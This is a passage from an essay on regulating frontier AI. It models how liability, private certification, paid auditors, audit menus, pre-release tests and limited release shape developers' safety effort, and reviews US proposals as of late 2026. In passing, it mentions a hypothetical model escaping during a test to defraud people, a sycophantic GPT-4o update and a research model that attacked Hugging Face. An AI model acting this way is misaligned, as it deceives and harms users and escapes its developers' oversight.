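It is less certain that the firms would take more care. Suppose the firm with $10bn has five richer rivals, which would split the $90bn it couldn't pay after a disaster, owing $18bn each. If the firm spends its usual $1m on care, the yearly risk of a disaster is 0.02%, and each rival would pay an average of $3.6m a year. If the rivals could get it to spend $5.3m, they would save $12.3m a year between them, or about $2.5m each. The extra care would cost $4.3m, so they would gain by paying for it together. But no rival would gain by paying for it alone,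 so each might wait for the others to act.

The firm that creates the risk also has no more reason to be careful than before, since it still can't lose more than $10bn. It will take more care only if its rivals find out what it is doing and can put pressure on it. A formula based on computing power and revenue wouldn't help, because taking more care wouldn't lower a firm's share.

Firms that inspect one another's safety work could also collude. They will learn about unreleased products, and they could use their meetings to agree on prices or keep an embarrassing incident quiet. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that rivals may break antitrust law even by exchanging safety information directly. He recommends that they use a government or private intermediary.

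### Certification in return for protection

Under Ball's own proposal, a government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own technical standards for safety and security. Developers could choose to be certified by one of these bodies, which would audit them once a year. In return, a certified developer would get a safe harbour that prevents people harmed by somebody else's misuse of its model from suing it under tort law. The developer would still be liable for harm from its own use of the model, for example if the model escaped during a test and defrauded people.

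Ball compares AI to the telephone network. If a fraudster uses a phone to rob thousands of people, the victims can't sue the phone company. He also expects victims to sue whoever has the most money rather than whoever is most at fault. His example is Manus, an agent that a Chinese start-up built partly on an Anthropic model. Ball thinks that if a firm had done harm with Manus, Anthropic would have been the easiest company to sue, however little it had contributed.

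The comparison with telephones works better for some kinds of misuse than for others. A phone company connects a criminal to a victim but doesn't explain how to make a pathogen. When a model supplies a skill that the criminal lacks, safeguards can prevent the crime, so the developer's effort matters more than a phone company's.

An obvious objection to the safe harbour is that it removes the reason for effort between audits. A developer that has passed its yearly audit could cut back on monitoring the next day and owe nothing if a customer then misused the model. Ball includes several safeguards against this:

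- The protection doesn't apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
- The private body can withdraw a developer's protection if it breaks the standards.
- The commission can take away the private body's licence if that body was negligent. All the developers it certified then lose their protection, which gives them a reason to avoid a lax certifier.
- As an option, lawmakers could limit the protection to smaller harms, such as property damage below $500m. Above that, the law might presume that the developer took reasonable care but let victims prove otherwise, or it might offer no protection at all.

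These safeguards deal with gross carelessness better than with ordinary carelessness. A developer that responds slowly to odd alerts probably isn't reckless, and the auditor may never notice. The threat to the certifier's licence could also be hard to use. If most leading developers chose the same certifier, the commission would have to strip nearly the whole industry of protection to punish one certifier's mistake. The optional ceiling looks more useful, because it gives developers a reason to prevent large harms even by means no auditor can see, provided they could afford to pay.

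Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much liability the developer would otherwise face. The earlier example of negligence involved two kinds of care, one visible to a court and one not. Suppose an auditor has the same limits. The certificate requires $2.4m of visible care, all the harm comes from misuse, and certification removes all liability for it. A certified developer then spends nothing on the care that the auditor can't see, and the yearly risk is 1.17%. The table compares this with the risk if no certificate existed:

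| Liability share without certification | Risk if no certificate exists | Does the developer seek the certificate? | Risk if the certificate exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.52% | No | 2.52% |
| 10% | 1.59% | Yes | 1.17% |
| 50% | 0.54% | Yes | 1.17% |

At a liability share of 5%, the developer expects to spend only $1.8m a year on care and damages combined, so it won't pay $2.4m for protection. At 10%, it accepts the certificate and becomes safer. At 50%, it also accepts it, but more than doubles the risk. With these invented numbers, the scheme helps only if the liability share is between about 8% and 16%. A stricter certificate would make certified developers safer but deter developers that face little liability.

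Better auditing would reduce the problem. Ball expects private bodies to invent new methods, including automated monitoring by AI agents, which could track how much care developers take throughout the year. He wants several bodies to compete so that they have a reason to innovate. But developers would choose their own certifier, and they may not favour the most thorough one.

### Paying the inspectors

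A government could encourage thoroughness by rewarding private regulators directly. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) simulated a market in which every AI company must use a private regulator. Regulators first decide whether to invest in good methods of detecting unsafe work. Companies see that decision and then choose whether to work safely or cut corners to finish sooner. The 50 regulators and 50 companies gradually copy whichever strategies earn the most.

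Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch works badly. If a regulator invests in good methods, the companies it oversees behave safely, so it catches nobody and earns no bounty. Regulators therefore stop investing, and the companies become unsafe again. Bova and colleagues instead recommend "vigilant" payments, where the government pays every regulator unless it discovers that the regulator missed unsafe conduct it should have found.

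Suppose good methods cost a regulator $1m per company and the government's payment is $2m. Under the bounty, a good regulator loses $1m because it has nothing to catch, while a bad one breaks even. Under vigilant payments, the good regulator makes $1m. The bad one makes $2m unless the government discovers its failures, in which case it makes nothing. Good methods are therefore more profitable only if the government discovers more than half of the failures.

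The government must therefore keep much of the expertise that private regulators were supposed to supply. Bova and colleagues accept that it must be able to monitor the market well. The government's task may be somewhat easier than the regulators', since an incident can expose unsafe work that was hard to spot in advance. But if incidents are rare, most failures will stay hidden unless the government runs some tests of its own.

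In the simulation, private regulators balanced safety against unnecessary delay better than direct government regulation did. Very generous payments caused too much regulation when the risk was low. The result also depends on whether companies can tell good regulators from bad ones. If they can't, a regulator's investment won't deter anyone until it starts to catch people.

### Letting developers choose their rules

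A government could offer developers a choice that reveals what they know about their own risk, instead of trying to improve the inspectors. The economist Roland Fryer proposed this in the Wall Street Journal in March 2026, arguing that laws such as New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act place much the same burdens on every firm and produce paperwork without revealing which firms are risky. Under his proposal, a firm could give a certified auditor full access and face light rules, or keep its secrets and accept strict liability for any harm.

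The first invented example gives plausible costs for the liability track. High effort costs $5m, and the expected damages are then $1m for a safe firm and $20m for a risky one, meaning a firm with a dangerous model. Suppose the audit track costs $2m, plus a fine of $100m if the auditor catches a risky firm there. If q is the chance of catching it, the costs are:

| | Audit track | Liability track |
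|---|---|---|
| Safe firm | $2m | $6m |
| Risky firm | $2m + q × $100m | $25m |

The safe firm chooses the audit. The risky firm chooses liability only if 2 + 100q is at least 25, so the audit must catch risky firms at least 23% of the time. If it catches only 15%, a risky firm expects to pay $17m on the audit track and chooses it too, as the safe firms do. When the audit meets the 23% threshold, the government learns each firm's type from its choice, without auditing the risky firms.

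The audit must also wrongly fine no more than 4% of safe firms, or they would prefer the liability track too. If the fine were raised to $500m, the auditor would need to catch only 4.6% of risky firms, but it could wrongly fine no more than 0.8% of safe ones. Whatever the fine, the audit has to be nearly six times as likely to fail a risky firm as a safe one.

Correct sorting doesn't ensure that safe firms take care. If firms on the audit track owe no damages, a safe firm has no financial reason to spend $5m on high effort. Without that effort, the harm it can be expected to cause rises from $1m to $10m a year. With the $2m audit, the total cost to society is $12m, compared with $6m if the firm had chosen strict liability. The auditor could insist on high effort, but the audit track would then cost the firm $7m, so it would choose liability instead. An audit that checked both type and effort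 would have to cost less than $1m to keep safe firms on the audit track.

The menu depends on firms knowing whether their models are dangerous, which developers often don't. An audit that catches 30% of dangerous models is good enough to sort firms that do know. But a firm that thinks its model has a one in five chance of being dangerous expects to pay $8m on the audit track and $9.8m on the liability track, so it chooses the audit. If its model is in fact dangerous, there is a 70% chance that the auditor misses it and the model stays under light rules. The liability track is also weak, because it is cheap for firms that can't pay for the harm they cause. A government would probably have to require insurance there as well.

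A related scheme gives unsafe developers a reason to stay out of the market. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, a provider pays an entry fee and then chooses a licence that ties its permitted earnings to its test results. Suppose the fee is $0.9m, and the provider may earn $1m if its model passes a randomly chosen test and nothing if it fails. A provider that knows its model's pass rate will enter only if that rate is above 90%. The paper proves that a regulator can design such licences to keep out every non-compliant provider and admit every compliant one only if any random mixture of non-compliant results also counts as non-compliant (with a technical condition about results exactly on the boundary). Checklists often fail this condition. Suppose a model must score at least 60% on each of two tests. A model that scores 100% and 20% fails, and so does one that scores 20% and 100%. But a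 provider that switches between the two at random averages 60% on each test and passes, although neither model is acceptable. The regulator can keep this provider out only by also excluding one whose single model scores 60% on both tests.

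## Using tests and liability together

Entry fees and menus are meant to get developers to reveal information. A government can also have someone test a model before release and leave the developer liable for harm afterwards. If testing keeps dangerous models off the market, a developer's effort prevents less harm, so the developer has less reason to make that effort. But a developer that learns from a test that its model is dangerous has more reason to be careful.

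### How a test changes the reason for effort

In the first invented example, high effort costs $5m a year and prevents nine tenths of the expected harm, which is $9m for a safe model and $180m for a dangerous one. High effort pays for the developer if:

liability share × harm that high effort prevents ≥ $5m

Without a test, one released model in five is dangerous, so high effort prevents an average of 0.8 × $9m + 0.2 × $180m, or $43.2m. The developer makes the effort if its liability share is at least 5/43.2, or 11.6%. Now suppose a test blocks 70% of dangerous models. Of every 100 models developed, 80 safe ones and 6 dangerous ones reach the public. High effort prevents less harm on average, so it takes a larger liability share to make it worthwhile:

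| What the developer knows about a released model | Chance that it is dangerous | Harm that high effort prevents | Liability share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because nobody tested it | 20% | $43.2m | 11.6% |
| It passed a test that blocks 70% of dangerous models | 7% | $20.9m | 23.9% |
| It passed a test that blocks all dangerous models | 0% | $9m | 55.6% |
| It is dangerous, and safeguards are in place | 100% | $180m | 2.8% |

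If the liability share stays the same, a better test can therefore increase the harm. The next table gives the expected yearly harm per model developed:

| Liability share | No test | Test blocks 70% of dangerous models | Test blocks all dangerous models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $48m | $20m | $8m |
| 15% | $4.8m | $20m | $8m |
| 30% | $4.8m | $2m | $8m |
| 60% | $4.8m | $2m | $0.8m |

At a share of 15%, the developer makes high effort if nobody tests its model, but not with the 70% test, and the harm rises from $4.8m to $20m. At 30%, it makes high effort after the 70% test but not after the perfect one. At 60%, it makes high effort whichever test is in use, so each improvement in the test reduces the harm. At 5%, the developer never makes high effort, so a test can't weaken its effort, and each improvement also reduces the harm.

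These jumps occur because the developer can choose only between two levels of effort. Some real decisions are like this, such as whether to have staff on call at night. If the developer can adjust its effort gradually, a test may reduce effort without increasing the harm. In the example where the yearly risk was 4%/(1 + e), suppose a test halves the underlying risk from 4% to 2%. With a liability share of 10%, the developer cuts its spending from $1m to $0.4m. The risk still falls from 2% to 1.4%, but it would have fallen to 1% if the developer had kept spending $1m.

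The calculation also assumes that the test never blocks a safe model, but this matters little for effort. If the 70% test also blocked one safe model in ten, the share needed would fall only from 23.9% to 22.6%. A stronger assumption is that the developer knows nothing about its model except the test result. A developer that already knew whether its model was dangerous would ignore the test when choosing its effort. At any share between 2.8% and 55.6%, it would take care with dangerous models but not with safe ones, and the 70% test would lower expected harm from $12m to $9.2m. Tests therefore weaken effort most in firms that learn about their models mainly from the tests.

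The bottom row of the first table matters because developers now release models that have reached their own danger thresholds, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra. Suppose the developer in the example releases every model but learns which ones failed the 70% test. At a liability share of 5%, it would put low effort into every model without the test. With the test, it puts high effort into the models that failed, and expected harm falls from $48m to $22.8m. That is nearly as good as blocking those models, if safeguards work as well as the example assumes. If high effort could only halve the risk from a dangerous model, the liability share needed would be 5% instead of 2.8%, and $100m of expected harm a year would remain even with full effort.

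### A minimum standard with liability above it

Economists studied the joint use of regulation and liability long before modern AI. Steven Shavell, who set out four considerations for comparing the two, also modeled their joint use in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984). In the model, the regulator can't tell how much harm each firm might do, so it sets one standard of care for all. Firms know their own risks but expect to pay for only part of the harm, because they might escape a lawsuit or run out of money. Shavell found that using both regulation and liability is generally better than using either alone. The standard should then be lower than it would be without liability, because liability leads the riskier firms to take more care than the standard requires.

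Suppose two developers each face a yearly risk of 4%/(1 + e), but one could cause $400m of harm and the other $1.6bn. The best spending on care is $3m for the first and $7m for the second. A regulator that knows only the average harm, $1bn, would make both spend $5.3m. Now suppose the riskier developer is rich and easy to sue, so it expects to pay in full, while the other expects to pay a tenth. These are the results:

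| Remedy | Less risky developer spends | Riskier developer spends | Average cost of care and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of $5.3m | $5.3m | $5.3m | $11.6m |
| Liability | $0.3m | $7m | $14.0m |
| Liability and a minimum of $3m | $3m | $7m | $11.0m |

Combining tests and liability gives the best possible result because the regulator can set the minimum to suit the developer that liability hardly affects. If the riskier developer were the one that couldn't pay, the best minimum would go back up to $5.3m and liability would add nothing. That case is more realistic for catastrophes, so Shavell's argument for a modest standard works better for ordinary harms.

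Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990), examined a different weakness of liability, which is that under negligence a firm often has to guess how much care a court will demand, and so may take too little or too much. With $1bn of harm and the same risk formula, the best amount to spend on care is $5.3m. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a court will ask only for the $2m that rivals spend, and a 30% chance that it will ask for $9m. The developer does best by spending about $2.5m and hoping for the lenient court. But if the court is equally likely to ask for $5.3m or $6.5m, the developer spends $6.5m, because a little extra care removes the whole risk of paying damages.

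Kolstad and colleagues showed that a safety rule set in advance can correct the shortfall. Like Shavell, they found that the rule should require less care than it would without liability. In the example, a required minimum would help in the first case but couldn't stop the developer from overspending in the second. Uncertainty about the legal standard is probably large for frontier AI, because courts rarely get the chance to clarify it. A government review could reduce this uncertainty by recommending particular precautions, but only if courts and victims could see the recommendations.

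### Limited release, then approval or withdrawal

A regulator who sets a standard of care needs some idea of the risk. For a new kind of model, there may be very little evidence, and people may disagree about it. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles work out the best policy for this situation.

Their model has two periods, a single developer and N households. In the first period the developer can sell licences to everybody, to some people or to nobody. A limited release, which they call beta testing, may reveal how harmful the model is. In the second period the developer can sell to everybody or withdraw the model. Let v be the most that a user would pay for a licence, and let h be the harm that each licence is expected to do to every household and to the developer itself. Without regulation, the developer counts only its own share of this harm, so in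 the second period it releases the model if v ≥ h. Society is better off with the release only if:

v ≥ (N + 1) × h

Liability can close this gap by making the developer pay for the harm to the N households. If the developer and society hold the same beliefs about the risk, the developer's calculation then matches society's, and it chooses the best test and the best release without further rules. This no longer holds if the developer is more optimistic than society about the risk.

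Suppose v is 100, N + 1 is 10, and society expects h to be 40. The outcomes depend on what the developer expects:

| Who decides | Expected h | Value of release | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 40 | 100 − 400 = −300 | No |
| Developer without liability | 5 | 100 − 5 = 95 | Yes |
| Developer with full liability and society's beliefs | 40 | 100 − 400 = −300 | No |
| Optimistic developer with full liability | 5 | 100 − 50 = 50 | Yes |

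The optimistic developer intends to pay for any harm, but releases the model because it expects little. Multiplying damages by more than about 2.1 would stop it. But a court can't tell in advance which developer is too optimistic and which has a model that really is as safe as the optimistic one believes its own to be. The same multiple would therefore also stop the developer with the safe model, even though releasing that model would be worth 50 to society.

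A government could instead use its own estimate of the expected harm to charge the developer before release. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this would lead to exactly the right decision only if the charge also corrected for the developer's optimism about the harm to itself. In the example, the second-period charge would be 395, made up of 360 (9 × 40) for the households and 35 (40 − 5) for the correction. However, the government can't observe the developer's beliefs, and the developer would save 35 by claiming to be as pessimistic as society.

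Setting the charge for the test period is harder still. The test in this model is a real release to real users, so it can do harm, and a larger test group is not always better. An optimistic developer expects good news from the test, so it overestimates what the test is worth and runs it on too many people. The best number of test users is:

μ = κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α)), up to a maximum of κ

Here κ is the number of users needed to reveal the risk for certain, and α, which is below 1, describes how quickly the chance of learning about the risk rises with the size of the group. Λ is the expected benefit of learning about the risk relative to the cost of exposing one more user. Suppose there are a million households, κ is 100,000 and α is ½. If Λ is 0.1 for society, the best group size is 25,000 users, which gives a 50% chance of revealing the risk. A developer whose Λ is 0.2 would choose 100,000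 users.

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a policy that doesn't require the regulator to know what the developer believes. The regulator first decides whether the risk is uncertain enough to need a test. If it isn't, the developer may release the model to everybody immediately. Otherwise the regulator limits the number of test users and afterwards either approves the model or orders its withdrawal. In the example, the regulator would approve the model if the test brought society's estimate of h down to 8, since 100 − 80 is positive, and order its withdrawal if the estimate were 12. Even when the test showed little harm, the regulator may have to withdraw the model if too much uncertainty remains. In the paper's economic model, this policy gives the best outcome for society even when the developer can't pay for all the harm, a case in which liability fails in both periods.

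A smooth price for risk fails because the developer's response to it depends on beliefs that the regulator can't see. But a tax that confiscated all the developer's revenue unless it chose the right number of users would have the same effect as the rule.

Three assumptions limit how far this result applies to frontier AI. The first is that withdrawing a model ends the harm, which it can't do once anybody has downloaded the weights. The second is that test users resemble later users, but people who plan to misuse a model may wait until everybody has access. The third is that the regulator shares society's beliefs and the developer is more optimistic. In September 2026 this disagreement was partly reversed. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development so that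 safety measures could catch up. The president, meanwhile, opposed binding rules. An approval stage adds no caution if the official in charge is more optimistic than the company.

### What the developer can still choose

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) reached a different conclusion in earlier versions of the paper, from December 2023 and January 2024. They recommended combining compulsory testing with liability and found that government approval alone was not enough.

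The difference arises mainly because the developer in the earlier versions also chose how novel to make its algorithm. More novel algorithms were more useful but had less predictable effects. A regulator who controlled only testing and release couldn't stop the developer from building something too risky. Unlimited liability could, because it made the developer take all the harm into account when it chose the design. If liability was limited to the developer's revenue, the developer still made the right decision about release once it had seen the test results, but it tested too rarely and chose the wrong level of novelty. Compulsory testing corrected both problems whenever a test was worth doing. When the risk was low enough for immediate release, testing only caused a delay, which Guerreiro and colleagues considered minor because a test is short compared with the product's life.

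In the 2025 version, the developer no longer chooses the design and the regulator controls the number of users in both periods, so liability has almost nothing left to influence. Disagreement about the risk also makes liability less reliable. The two results are compatible, because liability is useful for choices that the regulator doesn't control and works best when developers judge the risk correctly.

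Neither version of the paper includes the developer's effort after release. In the 2025 version, the developer chooses a price, the number of licences and the size of the test, and the harm from each licence depends only on the AI model's type. The paper therefore solves a problem of hidden type, and it provides no evidence that incentives to monitor, patch or answer incident reports after approval are unnecessary.

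Once the example includes effort, there is again a case for liability. Suppose the regulator approves the model after the test lowers the estimate of h to 8. The developer could then spend 15 to halve h to 4, which would save society 40. Without liability, the developer's own share of that saving would be only 4, so it wouldn't make the effort. With full liability and the same estimate, it would save 40 and make the effort. But a developer that still expected h to be only 1 would expect to save 5 and do nothing, even under full liability. Optimism therefore weakens the incentive to take care as well as the incentive not to release. A regulator can refuse to approve a model, but approving one doesn't make its developer careful, so the regulator would also have to require particular precautions from optimistic developers and check that they take them.

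A credible test could help here too. If the results bring the developer's estimate closer to everybody else's, the developer will expect to pay more in damages and so will take more care. Publishing the results would also let insurers and customers adjust their estimates. This benefit depends on the developer accepting the result, and it is smaller if only the government can see the results.

### Government reviews in December 2026

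The United States has the beginnings of a review before release, but it is voluntary. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, lets developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before they share it more widely. It applies to models that exceed a classified threshold for cyber capability. According to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), the order expressly creates no compulsory licence, preclearance or permit. Officials completed the testing framework by its August deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary cybersecurity assessments for companies.

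The order includes a step like a limited release, in which "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure, get the model before the public. But no decision to approve or withdraw the model follows. These partners also differ from later users in how they use the model, which is the difference that matters most, because a bank testing its own defences won't show what a criminal would do with it.

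The Federation of American Scientists criticises the order because the director of the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models exceed it, so nobody outside can catch an error. It also says the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. It suggests leaving the final decision with the agencies but having the models assessed by federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money. This would reduce the risk of error but cause some delay, and the assessments would still be secret.

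The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make reviews compulsory. According to MeriTalk, developers of covered models would have to give the NSA access to each model and information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which could be extended once by another 30. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release, but could release the model anyway if the government missed its deadline.

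Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes another bipartisan bill, from July, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of catastrophic harm. This power comes closest to the power of withdrawal in the 2025 paper.

| Regime | Is it compulsory? | What officials examine | What follows from a bad result |
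|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14409 and the August framework | No | Cyber capability | No binding consequence |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | Yes, for covered models | Cyber, chemical, biological and radiological capabilities | Developer generally has to carry out the NSA's recommendations |
| Shutdown bill | Yes | Capability for catastrophic harm | Government may order a shutdown |

The American AI Security Act would require a new review after a substantial modification, which partly addresses the problem of outdated test results. It would still miss many of the failures of 2025 and 2026. The update that made GPT-4o sycophantic had nothing to do with weapons or hacking. The research model that attacked Hugging Face had dangerous cyber abilities, but OpenAI never meant to release it, so a review tied to release would have come too late or not at all.

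Deadlines also favour release when the reviewers are short of staff. If the NSA finished only half of its reviews and blocked 70% of the dangerous models it did examine, it would block 35% of dangerous models overall. The deadline protects developers from indefinite delay, which is reasonable, but it makes the budget for testing as important as the legal power to test.

The government's civilian testing centre has a small budget. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, previously CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department and receives $10m a year, which Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts at about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI. The centre had no permanent director in November and had stopped publishing its reports. Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's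 staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will influence the findings, while others hope that closer contact will bring the centre more money and attention.

CAISI has technical experience. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also allow tests after release. These tests could help keep results current, but they depend on the companies' consent.

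The centre also lacks influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or the companies has a legal duty to act on its findings. The centre appears to have tested a model only days before the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, but the evaluation seems to have had little effect on the decision. The government can therefore stop a model without a formal review, although such decisions give developers little reason to take care, because they can't tell what evidence would have changed the outcome.

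Congress may give the centre more money. A bill that the House science committee approved unanimously would provide $20m a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs about $100m, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Great American AI Act, a broader draft he wrote with Representative Lori Trahan, would authorise that larger sum. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft would also stop states from passing their own laws on the development of frontier models. States could still regulate models after deployment and pass general laws that affect AI.

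Bills that Congress hasn't passed lapse when its term ends in early January 2027. The non-profit 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and follows AI policy, estimates that Democrats will hold at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the next Congress after the November elections. It thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to avoid a filibuster, but that overriding a presidential veto, which takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, would be much harder. It sees money for CAISSI as the most obvious AI measure to attach to a spending or defence bill that the president can't easily veto. More money for tests is therefore more likely than compulsory review, and better liability rules may have to come from the states or the courts.

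### Should passing a review protect a developer from lawsuits?

If reviews become compulsory, developers will probably argue that they shouldn't have to pay damages over a model the government has cleared. They would have a fair point about the decision to release, since the government would have had the chance to object. But protecting them from all liability would also remove their reason to take care after release.

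In the first invented example, suppose the review blocks 70% of dangerous models. A developer with a liability share of 30% still makes high effort on the models that pass, and the expected harm is $2m per model developed. If passing the review ended its liability, the developer would make low effort, which would save only $4.3m in spending on care and raise the expected harm to $20m. With a liability share of 15%, ending liability after the review would change nothing, because the developer already makes low effort once its model has passed.

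A shield is easier to justify when the review is voluntary, as it is under Order 14409, because it could persuade developers to take part. Suppose a blocked release costs $30m in lost profit. The review blocks 14% of all models, so taking part costs the developer $4.2m on average. A developer with a liability share of 10% expects to pay $4.8m in damages if it doesn't take part. It would accept the review in return for the shield, and the expected harm would fall from $48m to $20m. But a developer with a share of 30% would also accept, and the expected harm would then rise from $4.8m to $20m. The offer reduces harm only at shares between about 9% and 12%. That range is even narrower than the one for Ball's private certificates, which require some care.

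Under American law, a medical device maker's protection from lawsuits depends partly on how the device was reviewed. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred most state-law claims over a heart catheter that had gone through the Food and Drug Administration's full approval process for devices. The agency spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application, and the maker then needed permission for any change that affected the device's safety. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the court had allowed claims over a pacemaker that went through a much quicker review, averaging about 20 hours. Both cases applied a statute that expressly limits some state requirements for medical devices, so they don't set a general rule, but they suggest that protection from liability is easier to defend when the review is thorough and the product then stays the same.

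Drugs are a closer comparison for AI models, because people learn much of what they know about a drug's risks after it goes on sale. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court let a musician who had lost her arm after an injection sue the manufacturer, although the Food and Drug Administration had approved the drug's label. The court noted that manufacturers know more about their drugs than the agency does, especially once patients are using them and new risks appear. An AI developer also knows more about its model than a reviewer who saw it for 30 days, and it can change its product far more often than a drug company can.

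A narrower defence would fit these differences. If a victim claims that the developer should never have released the model, passing a review could count in the developer's favour, provided that the developer told the reviewers what it knew. Passing wouldn't help against a claim that the developer ignored abuse reports or failed to fix a known fault. The defence would end when a substantial modification made the review out of date. A developer that released its model because the government missed a deadline couldn't use the defence.

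Courts would sometimes struggle to separate the two kinds of claim. When somebody uses a model to attack a hospital, the cause may be an ability that the reviewers missed, an alert that nobody answered, or both. The victim would need the developer's logs to show which. A classified review would make this harder, because neither side could easily tell a jury what the government had found or recommended. A developer that uses a passed review as a defence could reasonably be required to keep those logs and show them to the court.
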